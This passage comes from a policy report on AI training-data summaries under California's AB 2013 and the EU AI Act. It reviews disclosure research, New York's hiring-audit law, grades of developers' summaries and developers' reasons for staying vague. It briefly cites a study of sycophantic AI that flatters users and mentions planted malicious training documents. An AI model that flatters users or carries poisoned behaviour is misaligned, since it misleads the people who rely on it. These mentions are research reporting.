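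Those surgeons may have differed in other ways too, so the team also ran an experiment. About 450 men watched videos of an actor playing the surgeon, and 74% chose surgery when he admitted his bias, compared with 65% when he didn't. This gap is much smaller, but the admission still made men more likely to choose the treatment he was biased towards. They seem to have taken it as a reminder that he was an expert.

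Sah found a similar effect among young adults who read a blog post recommending a website for finding flats. They trusted the blogger's expertise more when the post carried a bold notice that the website had paid her. Fewer than half could remember the notice afterwards. The effect shrank when Sah asked people to write down what they thought of the notice, so careless reading was probably part of the cause. Training data summaries may have the same effect, since most readers will at best skim them. A line about medical journals in a health chatbot's summary could easily make the chatbot seem more expert without showing how well it answers questions.

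But disclosure often doesn't change trust. At the Cleveland Clinic, Sah and others sent patients a letter before their appointments saying their doctor had a financial relationship with industry worth $20,000 or more. More than half of those patients knew about the payments when surveyed later. They trusted their doctors as much as patients who had received an ordinary letter, and were no more likely to miss or cancel the appointment.

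### Experiments with AI systems

Only a few experiments have looked at whether information about training data changes people's trust in an AI system. Cheng Chen and Shyam Sundar ran probably the most relevant one, with 430 people and a prototype classification system, for *Is This AI Trained on Credible Data?* (2023). Participants who saw well-labelled training data found the data more credible than those who saw badly labelled data, and so trusted the system more. The extra trust disappeared if the system then made racially biased predictions.

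These results are fairly encouraging, because people's trust depended on quality and they changed their minds when the system performed badly. But Chen and Sundar showed people examples of the data, which neither California nor the EU requires. The bias also appeared straight away, whereas an ordinary user may never see a chatbot's most dangerous failures.

People can miss serious problems even with the data in front of them. In a 2025 study by Chen, Eunchae Jang and Sundar, participants looked at training images for a system that recognised emotions. In some versions the happy faces were mostly white and the unhappy ones mostly Black, and most participants didn't notice.

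Taking part in training can also raise people's confidence. In *How Mock Model Training Enhances User Perceptions of AI Systems* (2021), people labelled training data for simulated self-driving cars. They felt more comfortable with the cars whose data they had labelled precisely, and expected more of them. Their confidence is reasonable if precise labels make a car drive better, but nobody in the study had to rely on the cars.

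Some evidence also comes from real use. Developers who share models on the website Hugging Face often post a "model card" describing how they made the model and what it is for. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 of these cards. It also reports an experiment in which detailed cards were added to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Weekly downloads of those models rose moderately. The models themselves hadn't changed, so better documentation increased their use without making them safer. That doesn't prove that anyone trusted them too much, since a developer has good reason to prefer a model with instructions. But the paper also found that developers had become more reluctant to write about their models' limitations, which are what a user most needs to know before relying on a model.

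Other kinds of AI disclosure tend to lower trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI. But people can become more suspicious without getting better at telling true from false. In one experiment reviewed in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), labelling a headline "AI-generated" made readers think it less accurate whether or not it was true, and whether a person or an AI had written it.

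People's stated trust in an AI may also differ from how they act on its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on 2,610 people who received advice from an AI that flattered them. A label warning that the AI tended to agree with users lowered their moral trust in it slightly, by 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far the advice swayed them. Disclaimers did not seem to make people very wary in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) either. Participants rated their trust in paragraphs of advice at 3.9 out of 5 on average and generally found them credible with or without a disclaimer.

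Whether disclosure raises or lowers trust therefore seems to depend on what it contains. If that holds for training data, a developer that admits to using millions of people's forum posts could lose users' trust, while a competitor that used the same posts but described them as publicly available information keeps it. Users would then be wrong about both models, and the first developer would lose customers for being honest.

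### Advisers who admit a conflict of interest

The best-known evidence that disclosure can make the discloser behave worse comes from experiments with jars of coins. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and assigned each to be an estimator or an adviser. Estimators saw a jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned up to $5 for guessing its value accurately. Advisers could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator.

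Some advisers earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. Others had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For half of this second group, a note in large type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages over six jars, which were actually worth $18.16 each on average.

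| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure made advisers inflate their suggestions by a further $4. Estimators became more sceptical, but they discounted the suggestions by only about $2.50 more. They earned about a fifth less than estimators whose advisers had hidden the conflict, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

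The experiment was flawed because people tend to underestimate how much is in a jar of coins, so inflated advice sometimes pushed estimators closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, but estimators lost money because individual guesses varied so widely.

Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137 on average, while those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,394. Estimators again earned less when the conflict was disclosed. Sah later repeated this experiment and also found that disclosure made the advice more biased, so that finding looks solid.

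*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) offers two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. They may also feel that they have done their duty by giving a warning, which the paper calls moral licensing. Follow-up experiments supported moral licensing more strongly. Participants thought it less unethical to mislead someone who had received a disclosure. The evidence on exaggeration was mixed, because a smaller group of advisers toned down their advice.

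Disclosure can also put pressure on the person who receives it. In another experiment, advisers earned a reward only if the person they advised chose the worse of two lotteries. Of the people advised to choose the worse lottery, 52% did so when the adviser didn't disclose the reward, and 81% did when the adviser disclosed it. People said they trusted the advice less after the disclosure but felt uncomfortable refusing it. The pressure fell sharply when someone other than the adviser disclosed the reward. This pressure probably matters little for a document on a website, since the reader isn't face to face with an adviser.

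### Whether developers would behave like the advisers

Later experiments found that disclosure makes advisers more honest when they can build a reputation over repeated rounds, or when the people they advise can punish them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made lying unrealistically easy to spot. Advisers knew the range in which the true answer lay, so any answer outside it was plainly a lie. But a doctor who recommends a drug made by a company that pays her may sincerely believe in it, and a patient can rarely prove otherwise.

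The effect of disclosure also depends on professional norms. In *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, Sah (2019) found that disclosure reduced bias where advisers thought they should put clients first, and increased it where looking after oneself seemed normal. Cain and Banker object that some of these experiments also made bad advice harder to excuse in the medical setting than in the financial one. They argue that once Sah corrected this, her results showed only that medical norms discourage deliberate lying.

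Evidence from medical practice is mixed. Research reviewed in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) found that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug. The later federal law, which makes drug companies' payments to doctors public, hardly changed the average payment but left fewer doctors receiving larger sums. Neither result looks much like moral licensing.

An AI developer differs in two ways from the students who gave advice about a jar of coins. It is an organisation, so the engineers who choose the data may never meet the lawyers who write the summary. It also usually chooses the data before it publishes anything, whereas the students knew when they gave their advice that a warning would go with it. Nobody has yet studied whether disclosure makes developers less careful. A manager might argue that the company can keep using a doubtful dataset because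 the summary already says it contains personal information, but this is only a guess.

Sah notes in a review that advisers are more likely to avoid a conflict of interest if they know, when deciding whether to accept it, that they will have to disclose it. Developers who know they must publish a summary of their training data may likewise clean up the data before training, though they have less reason to if the summary can describe a doubtful source in general terms.

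Developers also have the kind of excuse that Cain and Banker worry about. If a model gives someone dangerous advice, outsiders can rarely show that a particular dataset caused it, or that anyone at the company knew of the risk. The EU's large fines would apply to a false or missing summary, but not to lawful data that a developer chose carelessly and described honestly.

### Disclosure in place of stronger rules

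Cain and Banker share Ben-Shahar and Schneider's worry that disclosure takes the place of stronger measures, and suggest that this may be its most important effect. Loewenstein and colleagues give a similar warning, and Sah fears that disclosure policies make people complacent. All of them study disclosure, so their concern deserves some weight, but their experiments didn't test it.

*The Audit Society* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gives the fullest account of how disclosure might make people too confident. In the 1980s and 1990s, audits spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors often couldn't judge the quality of the work itself, so they checked whether the organisation had quality controls and kept the right records. Organisations then learned to produce good records.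 He called audits "rituals of verification" because they comforted people whether or not the work had improved. When something went wrong, people usually demanded better audits, and few asked whether auditing was the right tool.

Power's description is persuasive, but he was interpreting institutions and didn't measure how much false comfort they produced. His argument also doesn't fit training data summaries neatly, since nobody routinely audits them. The summaries could still turn into the same sort of paperwork, with a compliance team filling in the EU template every six months and engineers never looking at it.

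Monika Zalnieriute, a legal scholar, accuses technology companies of encouraging this on purpose. In a 2021 article she introduced the term "transparency-washing" for the way companies such as IBM, Google and Facebook promote transparency to draw attention away from their power and practices. Shen and colleagues cite her point that transparency-washing can create an illusion of real change. The fight over AB 2013 fits her argument only in part. The industry got the bill weakened, but xAI is suing to stop even the weaker version, which it would be unlikely to do if the law were useful cover.

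Privacy seals are a better example. Edelman writes that the companies behind TRUSTe preferred private certification to the regulation the FTC was threatening, and in 1999 the FTC endorsed seals as an alternative to comprehensive rules. This is about as close as the evidence comes to showing that a reassuring scheme delayed a stronger one. But the delay is hard to attribute to the seals, because the FTC reversed its position in 2000 and asked Congress for a privacy law, which Congress didn't pass.

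Turow and colleagues found that in 2012, 62% of people who misunderstood privacy policies thought existing laws and company practices gave consumers reasonable protection, compared with 40% of those who understood them. The gap was almost as large in 2009. The misunderstanding may have made people content with the law, but people who generally trust companies may also be more likely both to misread privacy policies and to think consumers are protected.

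### New York City's Local Law 144

The closest test of these ideas in AI is Local Law 144, which New York City began to enforce in July 2023. It covers software that scores or ranks people applying for jobs or promotions. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the software. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnic group. The law doesn't require the employer to stop using software that does badly in the audit, although ordinary discrimination law still applies.

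*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reported that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these disclosures and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if their hiring software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether it does. An employer without a published audit might use no such software, might think its software falls outside the definition, or might be ignoring the law. The paper calls this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell which it is.

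The city had done little to find out whether companies were complying. In December 2025, the state comptroller published an audit of the department responsible for enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, but when the auditors made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, three-quarters never reached the department.

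A job applicant who had heard that New York audits hiring algorithms for bias would therefore have greatly overestimated her protection. But Wright's team and the comptroller measured compliance and enforcement, and neither asked whether applicants felt protected or whether the city would otherwise have passed a stricter law. Local Law 144 shows that an AI disclosure law can be in effect with little compliance or enforcement, which makes false reassurance possible but doesn't show that it happened.

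### How disclosing auditors' fees led to a ban

Disclosure can also encourage stronger rules, sometimes after first delaying them. In 2000, the SEC proposed to stop accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audited, because a firm might hesitate to criticise a client that paid it so much. The big firms lobbied hard against the proposal, and the final rule still allowed much of this consulting. It instead required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work.

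The energy company Enron accordingly reported that in 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. The disclosure didn't protect Enron's investors, who lost almost everything when the company collapsed in late 2001 after overstating its profits. But it did show how much Andersen had stood to lose by upsetting its client. In 2002 Congress banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

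Disclosure began as a compromise that kept the ban from passing, but two years later the disclosed figures were some of the best evidence for the ban. The scandal probably mattered more than the figures, since Congress might have acted without them. Still, it is hard to argue from this case that disclosure makes legislators forget about a problem.

California's legislators also kept regulating AI after AB 2013, passing SB 53 a year later. The EU adopted its training data summary in the same act as its rules on risk, so the summary can't have replaced them. To help the case for stronger rules, training data summaries will need to contain something as plain as Enron's two figures. The EU's list of scraped domains might provide it, for example if a well-known piracy site appeared near the top. California's summaries are looser and may contain nothing a legislator could quote.

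## What developers have published so far

The list of scraped domains is probably the most useful part of the EU template, but a year after the duty to publish began, hardly anyone outside the companies had seen one. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) is by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin that finds and grades providers' summaries. By 7 August 2026 the group had assessed 38 of them and reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. The number of summaries has doubled since then, but their quality has improved much less.

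### From one sentence to a form

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the EU's rule took effect, and described its training data in a single sentence. The data included public information from the internet, information from business partners, and information provided by users, human trainers and researchers. Google published a longer list of similar categories with Gemini 3 Pro in November, and Mistral published a short paragraph with Mistral Large 3 in December. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reprints all three passages. None of them names a dataset or a website, although Mistral did say it had trained on what people typed into its own products. All three companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Open Future points out committed them to publishing a proper summary.

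*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a January 2026 search that found four public summaries of training content. They came from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and the image-generation company Bria AI. The search also found a file, posted by Microsoft with its Phi-4 model, that resembled the template but had a different title. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and xAI had published nothing in the required form.

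By July, Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* could compare summaries for eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. Maynard thought Anthropic, Mistral and xAI were absent mainly because providers have until August 2027 to publish theirs for models already on the market in August 2025. That doesn't fully explain Mistral's absence, because it released Mistral Large 3 four months after the 2025 cut-off.

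Many of the others published just before the AI Office gained the power to impose fines. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. GPT-5.5 had been available since at least April, when OpenAI (2026) described the model's data in almost exactly the same sentence it had used for GPT-5.

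On 7 August the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin counted 39 summaries and thought 20 more were missing. By early December its online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, and 46 models that needed one but didn't seem to have one.

Both figures are rough. There is no official register, so the first depends partly on how well the group searches. Microsoft accounts for 20 of the 80, and several of those are for old Phi models whose summaries aren't due until August 2027. The list of missing summaries is preliminary. It includes 14 Google models, though Google may think a document for a whole family of models covers some of them. It leaves out Alibaba and Baidu, although the group mentioned both in August when it complained that Chinese developers weren't publishing summaries.

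### How the Dublin group grades a summary

The graders ask 242 questions about each document. Some are simple, such as whether the provider gave a contact address, while others are about whether a reader could use the provider's answers. The graders score each question 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiply the score by a weight for the question's importance. They average the results within each section of the template and then across sections, and convert the final percentages to letter grades.

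Every summary gets one grade for transparency and another for usefulness. The transparency grade covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. The usefulness grade covers how easily people can find and handle the document, and whether its intended readers can understand it. The two grades can differ widely. For example, Kolibri-1, a model from the German company Aleph Alpha, has an A+ for transparency and a C+ for usefulness.

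Microsoft's Phi-4 document had the lowest grades in January and still has them. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had trained on public data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document had no section on user data. It scored 33% for transparency and 25% for usefulness, though Blankvoort and colleagues weren't sure that Microsoft had meant it as an official summary.

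These are some of the grades on the AI Accountability Lab tracker in early December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron and Monad | Pleias | A+ | A+ |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Apertus v1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
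| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

Ten of the 64 graded summaries have at least a B+ for both transparency and usefulness, and all ten come from small companies or non-commercial projects. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have never scored above C+ for transparency or C for usefulness.

Part of this gap comes from the grading method. Developers with simple data have less to explain. Bria trained only on licensed data, which the template requires very little information about, and the Swiss team got full marks on scraped data largely because it hadn't scraped any websites itself. The graders also treat optional fields as compulsory, so a provider can follow the law and still lose marks. Each section counts equally, so the document's layout and location affect the score about as much as its information on scraped websites.

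In the January assessment, one person scored each summary and a second checked the work. They recorded no disagreements, but this would be more reassuring if they had scored the summaries separately. They also used only the summaries themselves, so a clear and complete answer could have earned full marks even if it was false.

How well a model scores depends a lot on the criteria. *MÖVE* (2026), a German project that tests language models for use in government, scored the documentation of 39 models against 21 questions based on the AI Act. Apertus again came first, with 38 points out of 42. But Phi-4, which has a D and an F from the Dublin group, tied for third with models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, at 31 points. MÖVE's questions covered documentation in general, so a company can evidently do well on those and badly on the EU's summary.

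The graders openly want more disclosure. Mozilla paid for the research, and Maximilian Gahntz, one of the three authors, leads the Mozilla Foundation's work on AI policy. Mozilla and Open Future had earlier campaigned for a more demanding template, and the paper thanks Zuzanna Warso, who co-wrote Open Future's attack on the missing summaries. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an opinion article by Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), urged the Commission to prepare to act against "blatant non-compliance". The group publishes its notes on each model, so readers can check the criticisms. But a C grade from the Dublin group is not a legal finding, and the AI Office may be satisfied with less disclosure than the group wants.

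The grades rate the summaries and don't show how safe a model is. A model that gives dangerous medical advice could have an A+ summary.

### Apertus 1.5 and GPT-6 Astra

Apertus is a family of open language models from Swiss public research institutions, and its developers wanted it to comply with the AI Act from the start. GPT-6 Astra is one of OpenAI's leading commercial models. Both developers used the official template, so their answers are easy to compare.

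The template has a field near the top for the model the summary covers. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) listed four exact versions, such as "Apertus-1.5-70B-Instruct", and linked to them. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a single model name and adds that the information on types and quantities of data applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle".

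OpenAI's wording may be accurate, since later releases often differ from the first only in some extra training. But OpenAI has described the data for versions that didn't exist when it wrote the document, which it can do because the description is so general. A statement that a model learned from over 10 trillion tokens of text, some of it from the web, will stay true however much data the developer adds. By contrast, the Swiss team would have to publish something new if it released a fifth version.

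The Swiss team also published its summary faster than OpenAI. It released Apertus 1.5 on 14 July 2026 and last updated the summary three days later, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026). OpenAI took about three months to publish its summary for GPT-5.5. The summary for the first Apertus model was in the same online folder as the model itself, whereas OpenAI links to its summaries from a help page about the AI Act.

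OpenAI fills in most of the form. AI Accountability Lab gave OpenAI's form for GPT-5.5 93% for transparency on synthetic data and 90% on data processing, but only 48% overall for usefulness. The section on scraped data, which a newspaper or photographer would read first, did particularly badly, with 73% for transparency and 24% for usefulness.

The team behind the Swiss summaries told the graders early in 2026 that it would use their criticisms in its next summary, but that one got a B+ for transparency, down from an A for the first.

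### What the summaries leave out

The Dublin group's biggest practical problem has been finding the documents. Under the AI Act, providers should publish a summary alongside the model, but the group's graders wrote in August that they had found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages almost by accident. A paid specialist will eventually find the summaries, but an illustrator who wants to know whether her pictures were used for training may well give up.

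Google also published single documents for whole families of models, even where the models differed considerably. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for related models. The AI Accountability Lab found that these summaries often differed in important ways, including the date each model entered the EU market, which determines when the provider must comply.

Most providers mention Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, but don't say which version they used. Common Crawl publishes new versions periodically, and each contains different pages. If a developer named the version, a website owner could check whether her pages were in it, and therefore whether the developer could have trained on them. Otherwise, she would have to search every version and still wouldn't know which one the developer used.

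The missing domain lists are a more serious problem, because the template explicitly asks for them. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, accusing it of scraping users' comments to train Claude, but the graders found no information about scraped domains in Anthropic's summary. Some providers, including Mistral, also failed to name their crawlers. Website owners can often block a crawler, but they need to know its name.

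Other answers are too vague for a reader to rely on or a regulator to easily disprove. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain measures to filter out illegal content, and Anthropic wrote that it had collected "some data" up to a particular date.

In August the graders found that the section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok didn't mention removing child sexual abuse material or any other relevant measure. This omission is directly relevant to safety, though it doesn't prove that xAI failed to remove the material. After what happened with LAION-5B, it is an obvious thing to ask about, and an honest developer would have good reason to answer fully.

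The summaries contain some information that wasn't easily available before. Maynard thinks the answers on user data are the most revealing. OpenAI confirmed that it trained on data from products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Meta also said it trained on user data, while the developers of Apertus, Bielik and SmolLM3 said they did not. People who don't want their data used for training could use these answers to choose a chatbot. The summaries also make it fairly clear which models were trained on images, audio and video as well as text.

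The size ranges are much less useful. In a later comparison of eleven summaries, Maynard found six models in the top range for text and five in the middle one. The top range included Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a much smaller Hugging Face model with three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

### What developers posted in California

OpenAI and Anthropic published documents under AB 2013 when it took effect in January 2026, and Google posted one too. The law sets no format, and the three companies chose quite different ones. The table draws on an account by Shen and colleagues and on *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) by the law firm Goodwin.

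| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | A short summary touching on all twelve topics | A brief statement for all its generative AI services | A numbered answer for each topic, with explanations |
| Copyright | Includes data that "may be protected by copyright" and public domain data | May include protected material, used under licence or "pursuant to law" | Includes public content that others may own, and some in the public domain |
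| Personal information | May be present; OpenAI takes steps to reduce it | Some datasets include personal or aggregate consumer information, or both | May be present "incidentally" in web data; Anthropic has tools to obscure sensitive data |

Anthropic gave the most detail. It explained that it collects public web content with a general-purpose crawler, while OpenAI didn't describe how it collects such data. Neither company named any datasets. Although the new law covers twelve topics, OpenAI's list of sources is almost the same sentence it used for GPT-5, with synthetic data added.

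Google's statement covers a wide range of products, including advertising, phones, YouTube and the Gemini chatbot. The legislature wanted consumers to be able to compare competing AI systems, but they can't use this statement to compare Google's own systems with each other.

Companies also slightly avoid the question on copyright. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their datasets include protected material, and the datasets of a model trained on the public web certainly do. By writing that they "may", a company avoids admitting this in a document that a plaintiff's lawyer will read. Google was more direct than OpenAI about personal information, but still did not say which of its many products its answer covered.

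xAI has posted a summary too, while challenging the law in court. California does not appear to have taken action against any developer over these documents. Goodwin wrote in January that it remained to be seen how the state would enforce the act, and that many companies seemed to be waiting to see what the large developers posted. It expected them to follow OpenAI's and Anthropic's example. If the Attorney General leaves those first documents unchallenged, they will in practice become the standard for what a "high-level summary" means.

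### Why developers stay vague

A detailed summary can expose the company that writes it to expensive lawsuits. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books. California's maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so the state would have to prove 600,000 violations to collect as much. A company's lawyers may recommend disclosing as little as possible even if they find nothing illegal in the data.

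The comparison is a little unfair to the developers, because disclosure doesn't create the liability. A company that copied books unlawfully owes their authors the same amount whether or not it publishes a list. But the authors have to find out first, and a vague summary doesn't help them do that. Privacy claims work similarly. Goodwin suggests that Anthropic may have written more about personal information to head off such concerns, so detail can occasionally also protect a company.

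The EU's fines give developers more reason to disclose, but perhaps less than one would expect. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, so a company would need a turnover of $50 billion for it to match the *Bartz* settlement, and the AI Office is unlikely to impose the maximum for a missing list of domains. A developer facing a large copyright claim might still prefer to risk the fine.

Developers usually cite trade secrets as their reason for not disclosing more. Open Future suggests another reason. It says the main companies all trained on roughly the same public data, which was everything they could get, so proper summaries would contain nearly identical lists of domains, and the companies would rather not draw attention to this. If Open Future is right, the lists would be of little use to competitors, and the trade secret argument would be much weaker for web data than for licensed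 or specially made data. Its explanation is hard to check without the lists.

Open Future also thought in 2025 that the companies were delaying, each hoping that a rival would publish first. The dates on OpenAI's summaries fit this explanation well. The first company to publish a detailed summary takes the legal risk alone and shows regulators that the others could do the same.

Small open developers have very different incentives. Openness is one of their main selling points, and a good grade brings them free publicity. They also tend to use public datasets that others have already documented, which makes the form easier to fill in.

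### The companies' explanations and the AI Office's first requests

In January 2026, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Mistral did not reply. The template had been available for nearly six months by then. A large company with many products and several kinds of data has more to work out than a small research team, but it also has many more lawyers to do that work. In a later statement about the AI Act, OpenAI promised to keep strengthening its approach to compliance and to learn from regulators, and asked for rules flexible enough to adapt.

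Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the AI Office's supervision before August 2026 as very cooperative. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he saw this from their side. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that once the office's powers took effect, it could evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines. The office also opened a complaint tool and a channel for whistleblowers.

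On 24 August the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information. It asked some developers about security and more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had contacted developers who hadn't published a training data summary or hadn't answered its informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one, and can then be fined if it doesn't answer that.

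The AI Office has begun with developers who published nothing or didn't reply. This is a sensible start, because it is much easier to prove that a document is missing than that it is inadequate. According to the Dublin group's tracker, which cites Euractiv, the office is now investigating compliance with the summary rule. The office does not seem to have fined anyone over a summary so far, and there is no public ruling on whether a form without a list of domains is good enough.

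### What other measures of disclosure show

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly project by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their leading models, covering data, computing power, testing and what happens after release. Its latest edition appeared in December 2025, before AB 2013 took effect and before any large developer had filled in the EU template, so it shows what developers were disclosing without much legal pressure but can't show what either law achieved.

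*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 points in 2024 to about 41. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, though the index asks for only the five main sources for each way of acquiring data.

The fall in transparency scores is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers rewrote the questions for 2025, made several of them harder, and scored some secretive companies for the first time. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that only 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. Harder questions may have put some companies off, though companies also seem to have become less willing to take part.

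IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a humiliating score but gain nothing from an excellent one. The top three companies all sell mainly to businesses, which fits the idea that careful corporate buyers can get developers to disclose information, though with so few companies it might be a coincidence.

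None of the 80 summaries on the Dublin tracker are from IBM or Writer, which came second, and the tracker lists six of their models as missing summaries. Both companies were willing to answer a hundred questions from academics, so they seem unlikely to be withholding summaries to avoid disclosure. They may have overlooked the requirement, published their summaries somewhere obscure, or decided that the requirement doesn't apply to them. A missing summary is therefore weak evidence that a developer is secretive.

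In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) used 24 of the index's questions about pretraining to track disclosure across successive releases of 41 models with publicly available weights. Of 24 comparisons between successive releases, disclosure fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed level in 7. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 out of 24 to 3 over several releases. The score for Meta's Llama models fell from 10 to 6, then rose to 8 when Meta disclosed more about how it processed the data, but Meta did not resume listing its sources by name.

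Some of those losses may be less serious than the counts suggest, because a developer lost a point if it hadn't repeated the information or stated that it still applied, even if the old report was still online. AI also did the first round of scoring, although both authors checked every answer. In both their study and the index, no developer gave adequate information about how far its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate the model. This information matters for safety, but neither California nor the EU asks for it.

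### Box-ticking or a slow start

The AI Accountability Lab concluded in August that most providers were trying to "box-tick their way out of actual compliance". A more generous view is that the system is new, that the largest companies only began to take part in mid-2026, and that the AI Office has barely started to use its powers.

The timing strongly suggests that enforcement matters. The leading developers mostly ignored the duty for nearly a year, while it carried no fines, and published when fines became possible. In August the Dublin group had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. By December it also had documents from ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek. Some of this would have happened anyway as companies released new models, and the group may have become better at searching, but OpenAI's two summaries in the last three days of July are difficult to explain without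 the deadline.

There is much less evidence that enforcement has improved the summaries' contents. OpenAI finished its GPT-6 Astra summary on 2 September, nine days after the AI Office's first formal requests, and received the same grades as for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Seven of Anthropic's eight graded summaries have a C and a D+, and the eighth is only slightly better. Microsoft has made some progress. Its usefulness grade rose from an F for Phi-4 to a D+ for the image models MAI-Image-2 and 2.5, and then to a C for version 2.6.

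Most of the large developers' summaries are therefore largely box-ticking for now, but it is too early to tell whether they will stay this way. The companies avoided the one thing the AI Office could clearly punish, which was publishing nothing. The office has not yet told them publicly that answers hedged with "may" are unacceptable, or that they must name the version of Common Crawl they used. Its response to the missing domain lists will probably matter most. The template explicitly asks for these lists, so a provider that scraped the web and left them out cannot easily claim that it misunderstood. If the AI Office accepts a summary without the list from one large developer, the others will have no reason to publish theirs.

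## How much a description of training data reveals about a model's dangers

Even if every large developer completed the EU template truthfully, including the domain list, the summaries would reveal much more about some dangers than others. They would be fairly useful on illegal content, privacy and bias, where the risk often comes from a source the developer can name. They would reveal little about whether a model knows how to make a weapon, and almost nothing about whether somebody had planted malicious documents in the data or whether post-training had gone wrong. Experiments since 2025 show that training data strongly influences these last dangers too, but the differences that matter are usually too small or too specific to appear in a summary.

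### Illegal content, private information and bias

An image generator trained on illegal pictures may produce more of them. A truthful summary on the European Commission's form might show that a developer did nothing to keep such pictures out of its training data, or that it used a dataset with a known problem, such as LAION-5B. The summary wouldn't show how well any precautions worked, because a filter that missed half of the illegal material could have the same description as one that missed a thousandth of it.

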